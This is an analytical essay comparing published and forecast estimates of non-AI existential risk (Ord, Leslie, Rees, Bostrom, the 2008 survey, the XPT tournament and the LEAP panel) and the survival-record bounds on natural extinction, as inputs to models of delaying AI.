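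Either entry might include some AI risk. AI is not on Ord's list of "other" risks, but Aird could not tell exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. Ord mainly describes an AI system that seizes control, but also mentions other threats, such as a gradual handover of power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of very powerful ones. If his 10 percent estimate doesn't cover these, some of them may belong elsewhere in the table. For instance, a dictatorship that used obedient AI to stay in power forever would fit under dystopian scenarios. If systems short of superintelligence were enough to bring it about, it would still belong in the background hazard, as would a pathogen designed with an existing AI model.

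The 8.7 percent also differs slightly from the risk of spending a century without superintelligence. Ord thinks AI is about as likely as not to surpass humanity within the century, and that this will probably go well if it happens. If a well-behaved superintelligence would reduce the other dangers, Ord's figures already include some of that benefit. A world that waited the whole century would miss that benefit and face a somewhat higher risk. This makes little difference for a delay of a few years.

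Adding up the table by cause also hides how one disaster can make another more likely. Ord guesses that about a tenth of all existential risk this century, or about 1.7 percentage points, would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not fight each other. That is seventeen times the table's entry for nuclear war. Most of the difference must come from risks the table lists under other headings, probably including AI, which a war could make harder to govern. The nuclear entry alone is therefore not enough to estimate how much a more peaceful world would reduce the risk of waiting.

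### Ord's reassessment in 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reviewed the risks from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Ord said which way each risk had moved but gave no new probabilities, because the original figures were heavily rounded and none of the risks had moved far enough to change them.

The estimated climate risk had fallen for two reasons. Emissions were clearly no longer following the worst of the four pathways that climate scientists had used, and were heading somewhere between the two lowest. Scientists had also narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Much of the existential risk had come from the chance that the true value was above the old range. Ord notes that efforts to cut emissions made the world safer, whereas the research on sensitivity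 showed that it had been safer all along. Both are reasons to use a lower estimate.

Nuclear risk had risen, in part because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war. New START, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States, was due to expire in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had left the field. Ord expected arsenals to grow, perhaps by a lot. Larger arsenals matter for the second factor in the nuclear estimate as well as the first, because the book's figure was low partly because scientists knew of no way for a war fought with current arsenals to cause human extinction.

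Ord found that pandemic risk had changed in both directions, with no clear overall trend. Covid exposed weak institutions, and governments spent disappointingly little afterwards on defense against the next pandemic. Laboratories kept making pathogens more dangerous for research, and language models made it easier for people with little training to learn how to build a weapon. But several teams produced Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years, and Ord was hopeful about cleaner indoor air and genetic sequencing that can detect unknown pathogens. He also found mixed changes in AI risk. Companies were racing harder, governments were paying more attention, and the shift from game-playing agents to language models had both good and bad effects.

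The talk did not revisit the unforeseen and other human-made risks. The two clearest changes were in the risks from climate change and nuclear war, each listed at 1 in 1,000. Even if the nuclear risk had tripled and the climate risk had fallen to zero, the non-AI total would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage points.

### From judgements to policy calculations

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use Ord's figures to argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more government spending on preventing disasters, even if it gives no weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than the usual 10 percent of humanity.

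Shulman and Thornley start with three of Ord's per-century estimates: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, they combine to 17 percent per century, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is the same in every decade. World population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe that killed 5 billion would kill at least five people in nine. Each person's risk of dying in such a catastrophe over the decade is therefore at least 1.03 percent. After a small correction for people who will die of something else first, Shulman and Thornley conclude that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one of these disasters in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

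Their 17 percent is close to Ord's total of 1 in 6 only by coincidence. It leaves out the unforeseen and other human-made risks, which add about 5 points to Ord's total, and it uses the 5 percent chance that a full-scale nuclear war happens instead of the 0.1 percent chance that one permanently ruins humanity. That substitution is right for their purpose, because they assume such a war would kill at least 5 billion people, which would be a disaster for the people alive now whether or not civilization recovers. It would be a large error in a delay model. With AI removed, their inputs give a 7.9 percent chance of global catastrophe per century, which is close to the non-AI total from Ord's table, but the existential risk from the same two causes is only about 3.1 percent on Ord's figures.

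Shulman and Thornley acknowledge doubts about several of the steps. Their own estimate for nuclear war is about 3 percent. The risk from AI and pandemics may be lower this decade than later if the most dangerous period is more than ten years away, though humanity may also be better prepared by then. The 3 percent for engineered pandemics is probably too low for their purpose, since it leaves out pandemics that kill billions without ending humanity's prospects. They argue that the estimates need not be exact, because their conclusion often requires only that the risks exceed some low value. Precision matters more in a delay model such as Binder's, where an error in the hazard carries over almost directly to the acceptable AI risk.

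### Leslie, Rees and Bostrom

In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie felt "inclined to say" that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries was perhaps as high as 70 percent, which leaves a risk of 30 percent. *The end is nigh* (Leslie 1996), published a month before the book, gave a risk of 40 percent. A review of hazards, including nuclear and biological war, ozone loss, runaway warming and physics experiments, had first suggested a risk of only about 5 percent, which Leslie called a "guesstimate". The Doomsday argument raised that estimate to 40 percent.

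The cosmologist Brandon Carter devised this argument, which treats a person's place in human history as evidence about how long humanity will last. Leslie estimates that about one in ten of all people born so far are alive today. If humanity dies out soon, people living now have a fairly ordinary place among all humans. If it lasts for many more centuries, only one human in 10,000 will have lived at the same time as us, and if it settles the galaxy, fewer than one in ten million will have. Leslie argues that we should hesitate to believe we are so unusual, and should therefore think early extinction more likely than the hazards alone suggest.

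Applied mechanically, the argument would raise a 5 percent risk to 98 percent. That figure follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, if being alive now is a thousand times more probable given early extinction than given long survival. Leslie moves only to 40 percent, as though the evidence favored early extinction by about 13 to 1, and the article does not explain why the update should be that size.

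Many critics reject the argument altogether. Mark Greenberg, in *Apocalypse not just now* (London Review of Books), calls it a case of "probabilistic illusion" that rests on hidden assumptions. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), says it may be sound in theory but that humanity's situation does not meet some of the conditions for applying it. The engineer Ronald Bracewell, in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996), complained instead that after a long technical discussion of separate risks, Leslie declined to combine them mathematically and simply reported a feeling about the total.

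Without the Doomsday argument, Leslie's estimate is 5 percent over five centuries, or about 1 percent a century. Even this lower figure includes the possibility that intelligent computers replace people, so it does not measure only the risk from causes other than AI.

The astronomer Martin Rees gave a much higher figure in the 2003 book *Our Final Century*, but for a different outcome. Tickell's *A darker future for our pale blue dot* quotes Rees as putting the odds at "no better than 50-50" that "our present civilisation on earth" will last until 2100. A collapse followed by a recovery would count as civilisation failing to last, but not as an existential catastrophe. When Gizmodo asked nearly ten years later whether the odds had changed, Rees said they were about the same, but spoke of an event that would "significantly set back civilization", which may include less severe events.

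Others have often reported Rees's figure as a stronger claim. *The Economist* (2019), introducing an interview with Rees, described it as a risk of about 50 percent that humans go extinct by 2100. Bostrom's 2009 summary describes it as the odds that "we" survive the century. Deriving an existential risk from the figure requires an additional estimate of how often civilization would fail to rebuild.

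Rees's number is a judgement, and neither he nor others cite the Doomsday argument as a basis for it in their accounts. Rees arrived at it after surveying the ways humanity could destroy itself, according to Illing (2018), in *Vox interviews Martin Rees*. In Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, Rees denies predicting the end of the world and says that his book quotes specialists where possible because he is not an expert in many of the relevant sciences.

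In a 2002 paper, Bostrom gave his "subjective opinion" that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 percent, and added that the best estimate may be considerably higher. The passage gives no deadline, although his 2009 summary says "in this century". He based the opinion on a review of particular technologies and on several indirect arguments, including the apparent absence of other civilizations in space and the possibility that people are living in a computer simulation. The 25 percent is a total for all existential risks, including AI and the shutdown of such a simulation, and the paper does not estimate how much of it would remain without AI.

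In 2009, Bostrom suggested that publication bias might explain why these opinions were so alarming. People who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them.

### The 2008 conference survey

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The survey reached only people already interested in the subject. Sandberg and Bostrom call it informal and do not report how many people answered. The table gives the median answers.

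| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
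| The biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | – | – | 19% |

The 19 percent estimate is higher than Ord's 17 percent, even though it covers only extinction rather than all existential catastrophes, and a slightly shorter period. Dividing out the 5 percent for AI leaves about 15 percent, whereas combining the estimates for the other causes, counting nuclear wars only once, gives about 11 percent. These figures may differ because medians of separate questions need not combine to the median of the total. Respondents may also have reserved some probability for causes missing from the list, such as the climate disasters or totalitarian world government that several of them suggested.

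Nanotechnology, which means building materials and machines molecule by molecule, accounts for nearly half of the 11 percent. Respondents thought nanotechnology weapons were as likely as AI to cause extinction. Twelve years later, Ord put nanotechnology in a group of five risks to which he gave a combined chance of 2 percent. Estimates for technologies that do not exist yet depend heavily on which ones worry experts at the time.

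Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, which would push the medians up if some people left a question blank because they thought the probability was zero. They also warn of the availability heuristic, the tendency to overrate dangers that come easily to mind, and of unpacking bias, the tendency to assign more probability to an event when it is divided into named parts. The survey form listed eight ways for people to die, which encourages both biases.

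### Averaging the estimates

Aird's database gives a mean of 18.2 percent a century for eight estimates of total risk, including those of Ord, Leslie, Rees and the conference survey, but the individual figures range from about 1 percent to 51 percent. One of the lowest comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, who put existential risk in the twenty-first century at 1 percent, a tenth of Ord's figure for AI alone.

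The average mixes incompatible quantities. The highest estimate, from Rees, concerns the survival of present civilization, and removing it lowers the mean to 13.5 percent. At least two of the others, from Leslie and from a 2016 paper by Fergus Simpson, draw on the Doomsday argument. All eight estimates include risk from AI, so the average would greatly overstate the background hazard for anyone who, like Ord, thinks AI is the largest single risk.

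Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards and found that every method behind them had advantages and drawbacks, and that none was best. Aird says that many of the people who made such estimates had probably seen or discussed one another's numbers. Ord's total and the survey's differ by only about two percentage points, but this agreement is weak evidence for either, because Ord belonged to the same small research community as the people who ran the survey.

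## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Most of the estimates in the previous section come from people who study existential risk, many of whom had seen one another's numbers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) added superforecasters from outside the field, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within about two years. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 participants (80 experts and 89 superforecasters) estimate long-run risks, argue about them and estimate them again.

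### How the tournament worked

The institute recruited experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, research laboratories and organizations that work on existential risk. Some specialized in AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats, and others studied existential risk in general. They were not a representative sample of their fields. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cite two relevant figures from the full report. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long treated existential risk as a priority, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51 percent among experts and 19 percent among superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The experts' forecasts are only partly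 independent of Ord's and the 2008 survey's.

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Later each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts for another round of debate, and everyone forecast again. Teams also wrote up the main arguments on each question.

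Accurate forecasts about 2100 are hard to reward because the outcome is decades away and nobody could collect a reward after human extinction. The institute therefore used "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those whose predictions came closest scored highest. The institute also offered bonuses to people who combined good reciprocal scores with persuasive written arguments.

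In both groups, participants with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. That would favor the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting other people's answers are also good at predicting events. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports some evidence of such a link for short-range questions, but nobody knows whether it holds over decades. Superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting one another's answers, and they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' answers.

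### The median forecasts

The table gives each group's median forecasts for 2100. As before, catastrophe means more than 10 percent of humanity dying within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
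| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Non-human causes other than pathogens | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.0043% | – |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

For nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI, the expert columns show the median for specialists in each hazard. The bottom row covers experts in all fields.

The two groups rank non-AI hazards differently. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. The specialists' median estimate for engineered pathogens was nearly twice their median for nuclear weapons. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is more than thirty times his estimate for nuclear weapons, though his figures cover every kind of existential catastrophe, not just extinction.

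The pathogen figures are weaker evidence than the rest. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the institute kept questions about catastrophe or extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament, because debating how a pathogen could kill billions might produce ideas useful to someone who wanted to do it. Participants instead answered these questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without discussion or written arguments. The second survey had answers from 73 superforecasters but only 7 biorisk experts, down from 14 in the first, so the experts' 1 percent estimate for extinction from engineered pathogens is the median of seven answers. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' estimate for the same outcome fell by about a factor of ten, while the experts' rose slightly.

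Williams also lists a 2021 forecast from Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions. Its users gave a 0.17 percent chance that biological causes would cut the world's population by more than 95 percent by 2100. At today's population, such a decline could leave up to 400 million people alive, so the forecast implies a lower chance of biological extinction, perhaps much lower. The 0.17 percent figure falls between the superforecasters' total for both kinds of pathogen, 0.012 percent, and the experts' 1.01 percent. For comparison, Hadshar cites a Metaculus forecast of 1.9 percent for extinction from AI by 2100.

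### Where superforecasters and experts disagreed

The groups disagreed more about extinction than about catastrophe. Nuclear experts' estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but their estimate for nuclear extinction was more than seven times as high. For engineered pathogens, the experts' estimate was nearly four times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and a hundred times for extinction. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether anyone would survive a disaster, which matters more to the background hazard than the chance of the disaster.

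The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* suggests that the groups may have disagreed mainly about nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked the sunlight. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Nobody has been able to test the climate models, and some forecasters distrusted the research because many of the researchers have campaigned for arms control. Those who thought extinction very unlikely pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live in places nobody would target, such as Arctic tundra and remote Pacific islands.

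Participants also disagreed about how often to expect a nuclear war. Forecasters tend to start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Most participants took the base rate of nuclear catastrophe as zero, since Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than one person in ten worldwide. Others counted any hostile use of nuclear weapons, which gives one or two events in 77 years. One team observed that this choice could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. Some tried counting near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and estimating how likely each was to have ended in war, but that requires a guess about every incident, and some incidents may still be secret.

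In a second post on the tournament, Williams reports that both groups gave about a 6 percent chance that world production of staple crops would fall by at least 70 percent within three years before 2100. Most teams thought nuclear war was the most likely cause. The groups roughly agree on the chance of such a fall but differ sevenfold on the chance of extinction from nuclear war, so part of their disagreement is probably about how many people would still find food.

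### When the risk falls

The superforecasters' answers for earlier dates matter for a short delay, because they did not spread the risk of extinction evenly over the century.

| Superforecasters' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, all causes | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| Catastrophe, nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Extinction, all causes | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
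| Extinction, AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction, non-human causes other than pathogens | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |

The superforecasters placed only about a hundredth of the total extinction risk to 2100 in the years from 2023 to 2030, which make up about a tenth of that period. They placed hardly more of the nuclear extinction risk in those years, but about an eighth of the risk of nuclear catastrophe. They also placed about a tenth of the risk from non-human causes there, as one would expect for asteroids. They may have thought that today's arsenals could kill a tenth of humanity but not all of it, and that later arsenals might kill everyone. They expected more nuclear warheads and more nuclear-armed countries than the experts did. Another possible explanation is that people are bad at telling a chance of one in 10,000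 from one in 1,000. Spreading the superforecasters' 1 percent evenly over the century would give about ten times the extinction risk they gave for the years to 2030.

The groups also seem to have expected the danger to ease after 2100. When the institute asked when humanity would go extinct, the median answer was the year 15,000 among superforecasters and 6261 among experts. If the average yearly risk they gave for the period up to 2100 continued afterwards, humanity would have an even chance of being extinct by about 7400 on the superforecasters' figures and by about 2900 on the experts'. Their later dates imply that the yearly risk eventually falls, as it does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. In their written arguments, however, teams disagreed about whether humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils". All of these figures include the risk from AI.

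### The spread among individuals

Forecasters disagreed enormously, which the medians don't show. The next table combines both groups' forecasts for extinction by 2100. The percentiles exclude people who answered exactly zero.

| Cause of extinction | Answered zero | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 5 of 157 | 0.001% | 2.2% | 49% | 96% |
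| AI | 7 of 163 | 0.00009% | 1% | 37% | 92% |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 of 161 | 0.0007% | 0.1% | 4% | 50% |
| Non-human causes other than pathogens | 9 of 159 | 0.000015% | 0.005% | 1% | 50% |

For extinction from all causes, the 95th percentile estimate is about 50,000 times the 5th. The lowest answer above zero was about one in 100 billion. All five people who gave exactly zero for the total were superforecasters, as were eight of the ten who gave zero for nuclear weapons. People who answered zero presumably meant only that the chance was too small to bother writing down, since a literal zero would mean that no evidence could ever make extinction credible. Participants disagreed less about nuclear weapons than about AI or non-human causes, but the 95th percentile for nuclear weapons is still nearly 6,000 times the 5th.

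The medians look more certain than the underlying forecasts. One reader of the institute's announcement noted that the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the superforecasters' median total is only about twice the lower end. Another reader replied that the interval describes how precisely the study estimated the group's median. It gives little information about how far apart the highest and lowest forecasts were, or how unsure each forecaster was.

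*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, despite the incentives to share their best arguments. Several participants later blamed the format, in which teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous participants argued through written comments and often waited more than a week for a reply. But a better format might not have helped much. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told 80,000 Hours about a later project in which 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the question. By the end they largely understood one another's arguments but had hardly converged.

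Karger thinks that such disagreements may come from something more general than views about AI, such as a sense of how fragile or resilient the world is. The tournament's results fit this, since participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and pathogens. A delay model needs both an AI risk and a background hazard. An analyst who takes the AI risk from the experts and the background hazard from the superforecasters will get a strong case for waiting, but few participants would hold that combination of views, so it is safer to take both figures from the same people.

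### Why the medians do not add up

Like Ord's table, the tournament has no figure for the risk from everything except AI. Subtracting the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for AI from their 1 percent total leaves about 0.62 percent. Adding up the four named causes other than AI gives only 0.09 percent, about a seventh as much.

The experts' extinction figures have the same mismatch. Their total without AI is about 3 percent, but nuclear weapons and pathogens account for only a little under 1.6 percent. For catastrophe, the named causes exceed the total without AI. They combine to nearly 12 percent, while removing AI from the 20 percent total leaves about 9 percent.

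Neither mismatch means that any forecaster was inconsistent, because the medians for individual causes need not add up to the median total. Suppose three forecasters each put total extinction risk at 1 percent, one entirely from nuclear war, one entirely from pandemics and one entirely from AI. The median total is 1 percent, but the median for each cause is zero because two of the three forecasters gave it zero. Suppose instead that one forecaster gives 5 percent to nuclear war only, another gives 5 percent to pandemics only, and a third gives 5 percent to each. The medians for the two causes add up to 10 percent, but the median total is 5 percent.

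Other factors probably contributed too. The institute asked about the total separately, so participants could allow for dangers that had no question of their own. Its extinction questions about specific human-made causes covered only AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, which left out climate change, nanotechnology and anything nobody has thought of yet. Ord attributed more than half of his non-AI total to such omitted causes. Different people also answered different questions, especially in the pathogen surveys.

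The superforecasters' medians are therefore compatible with a non-AI extinction risk by 2100 of about 0.1 to 0.6 percent, depending on whether the gap reflects worries about unlisted dangers or just the fact that medians don't necessarily add up. Subtracting each person's AI risk from that person's own total, then taking the median of the results, would settle the question.

The group's means, unlike its medians, add up across causes if each participant's own figures do. The participants' forecasts, converted to yearly rates and averaged without the zeros, come to 0.165 percent for all causes. AI accounts for 0.120 of this, nuclear weapons for 0.021 and non-human causes for 0.008, which leaves a plausible 0.016 for pathogens and everything else. On this method the rate without AI is about 0.045 percent a year. But the mean total is nearly six times the median, because a few very high forecasts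 dominate it. One participant, who put extinction at 96 percent, accounts for about a sixth of the mean. An analyst who uses means so that the figures add up is therefore relying heavily on a handful of people.

### How accurate the short-run forecasts were

Some of the tournament's questions were about the near future, so that the outcomes could later show who had forecast well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Those 38 dealt with bioweapons, nuclear weapons, AI progress, renewable energy and carbon capture.

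Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median was somewhat more accurate than predicting no change, but no more accurate than extending current trends.

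Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. People who expected slow AI progress in 2022 had less reason to worry that AI models would help someone build a bioweapon, so their pathogen forecasts may also be out of date. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate all technology.

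The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts deserve more trust, but the correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates for 2100 were all close to zero. So a reader can't discount the experts' higher figures on the ground that experts forecast badly, and the superforecasters' general reputation is a weaker reason to prefer their figures than it seemed in 2022.

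The scores are even weaker evidence of which group has the level of risk right. Many of the short-run questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster who gave such an event a 1 percent chance would score almost the same as one who gave it 0.01 percent, though their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, and disputes about extinction risk involve differences of this kind. Even a century of survival would barely help distinguish a yearly extinction risk of 0.01 percent from one of 0.1 percent, because humanity's chance of surviving the century would be about 99 percent in the first case and 90 percent in the second. The questions that resolve in 2030 should give better evidence of who forecasts well over eight years, especially on AI, but they can't test the extinction figures directly.

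Karger acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to elicit reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. The wording of a question can change the answers enormously, as a later section describes.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked about global catastrophe in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Panelists estimated the chance of a catastrophe on the same scale as the XPT's, both from AI and from any cause, under different scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

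With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 10 percent chance of one from AI. With slow progress, the figure for AI fell to 2 percent. The institute also calculated the share of total risk each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about 67 percent in the rapid scenario and 30 percent in the slow one.

The slow scenario is closer to a world in which AI is delayed. The institute's summary gives no total risk for it, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. If the 2 percent risk from AI is 30 percent of the total, the total is a little under 7 percent, and other causes account for nearly 5 percentage points. Dividing one median by another is risky for the reasons given above, but it works in the rapid scenario, where 10 divided by 15 gives the same 67 percent that the institute found from the individual answers.

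| Forecast of global catastrophe by 2100 | All causes | AI | Remainder after removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 9% | 2% | About 7% |
| XPT experts, 2022 | 20% | 12% | About 9% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | 15% | 10% | About 5–6% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow AI progress | About 7% (inferred) | 2% | About 5% (inferred) |

The remainders are much closer together than the AI figures, which range from 2 to 12 percent. But they all concern global catastrophe, so the background hazard could be much lower. The LEAP panelists are experts on AI with no special knowledge of nuclear war or disease, and they may have given those subjects less thought.

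The remainder is about the same under slow and rapid progress. If the experts shared the usual assumption in delay models that an aligned superintelligence would end most other dangers, the remainder should be clearly smaller under rapid progress. The comparison is only suggestive, because the rapid scenario stops at AI that equals or surpasses the best people, which may be well short of superintelligence, and leaves open whether the systems are aligned. Some experts may also have thought that AI would prevent some disasters and make others worse.

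A delay would also differ from the slow scenario because AI systems already in use when the delay began would stay in use, and some of them may do much more than assist. Panelists disagreed about how to count the harm such systems might help cause. Those who attributed most of the total risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine, while those who gave AI a smaller share treated war and disease as large dangers in their own right. If an expert in the first group counted a pandemic designed with an existing model as an AI catastrophe, subtracting the AI share would also remove a danger that persists during a delay, and the remainder of about 5 percent would be too low.

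## Estimates for natural hazards, climate change and nuclear war

Philosophers and forecasters have to rely on judgement to estimate most of the risk from causes other than AI, except for natural hazards. Humans have survived asteroids, volcanoes and disease for as long as the species has existed, and this long record limits how high the extinction risk from them is likely to be.

### The limit set by human survival so far

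Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use how long humans have survived to put an upper bound on the yearly risk of natural extinction. They assume this risk, μ, is constant, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), as in Binder's model. Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, which gives a survival record of roughly 200,000 years. The chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million if the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, and one in ten if it were 1 in 87,000. They conclude that the true risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000.

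The limit also covers natural hazards that nobody has thought of, because they would have had the same 200,000 years in which to kill everyone.

The limit becomes stricter if the count starts earlier.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly hazard that makes survival a one-in-ten event | Yearly hazard that makes survival a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
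| Fossils from Morocco with some older features | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A hazard of 1 in 87,000 a year comes to about 0.11 percent a century, and 1 in 870,000 to about 0.011 percent. Ord's 0.01 percent for all natural risks is just under the strictest of these limits. That limit is also the least secure, because it is based on the survival of the genus *Homo*, which lasted two million years while several of its species died out. The median species in the human family lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps. That suggests a yearly hazard of very roughly one in a million, though our own ancestors probably drove some of those species to extinction.

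These limits describe how surprising our survival would be at a given hazard, not the probability that the hazard is low. Someone with strong independent reasons to believe in an annual hazard of 1 in 50,000 could still believe it, since the chance of surviving 200,000 years would then be 2 percent, which is unlikely but not absurd.

### Whether observers could have seen anything else

Anyone who studies the fossil record belongs to a species that survived long enough to develop science. If that always takes 200,000 years, every scientist's species will have survived for at least 200,000 years, however dangerous its world was. That record of survival would then give them no information about the hazard.

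Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the bias is small unless science could not have arisen much sooner. Suppose the hazard were 1 in 1,000 a year and science arose by chance, after a million years on average. Nearly all such species would die out before developing science. The few that did develop it would typically have done so after about a thousand years, so their scientists would look back on a short record. Our record is about 200 times longer, so it is still evidence against a hazard that high. In this version of the model, however slowly science tends to arise, the one-in-a-million limit rises only from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, and the one-in-ten limit from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

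The reply fails if science takes a fixed length of time to develop, or requires so many steps in sequence that it could practically never arrive early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. At an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species that needed exactly 200,000 years to develop science would survive long enough only once in several hundred million attempts. Anyone who accepts luck on that scale has to explain why similar luck could not have brought science early. Archaeology offers some evidence that the pace of development varied a great deal, at least for art and advanced tools. Both appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

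Extinction rates among other mammals provide a check that largely avoids the problem, because we could ask the question regardless of how long most other mammal species lasted. The highest rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for a typical species. That is well within the limits derived from humanity's 200,000-year survival record.

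### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

The rates of particular disasters give a second check. Asteroids at least 1 kilometer across hit the Earth about once in 500,000 years, and those at least 5 kilometers across about once in 6 million. Some researchers think the smaller ones would not even cause a global catastrophe. Impacts that throw up enough dust to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once in 15 million years. Stars explode close enough to matter roughly once in 100 million years.

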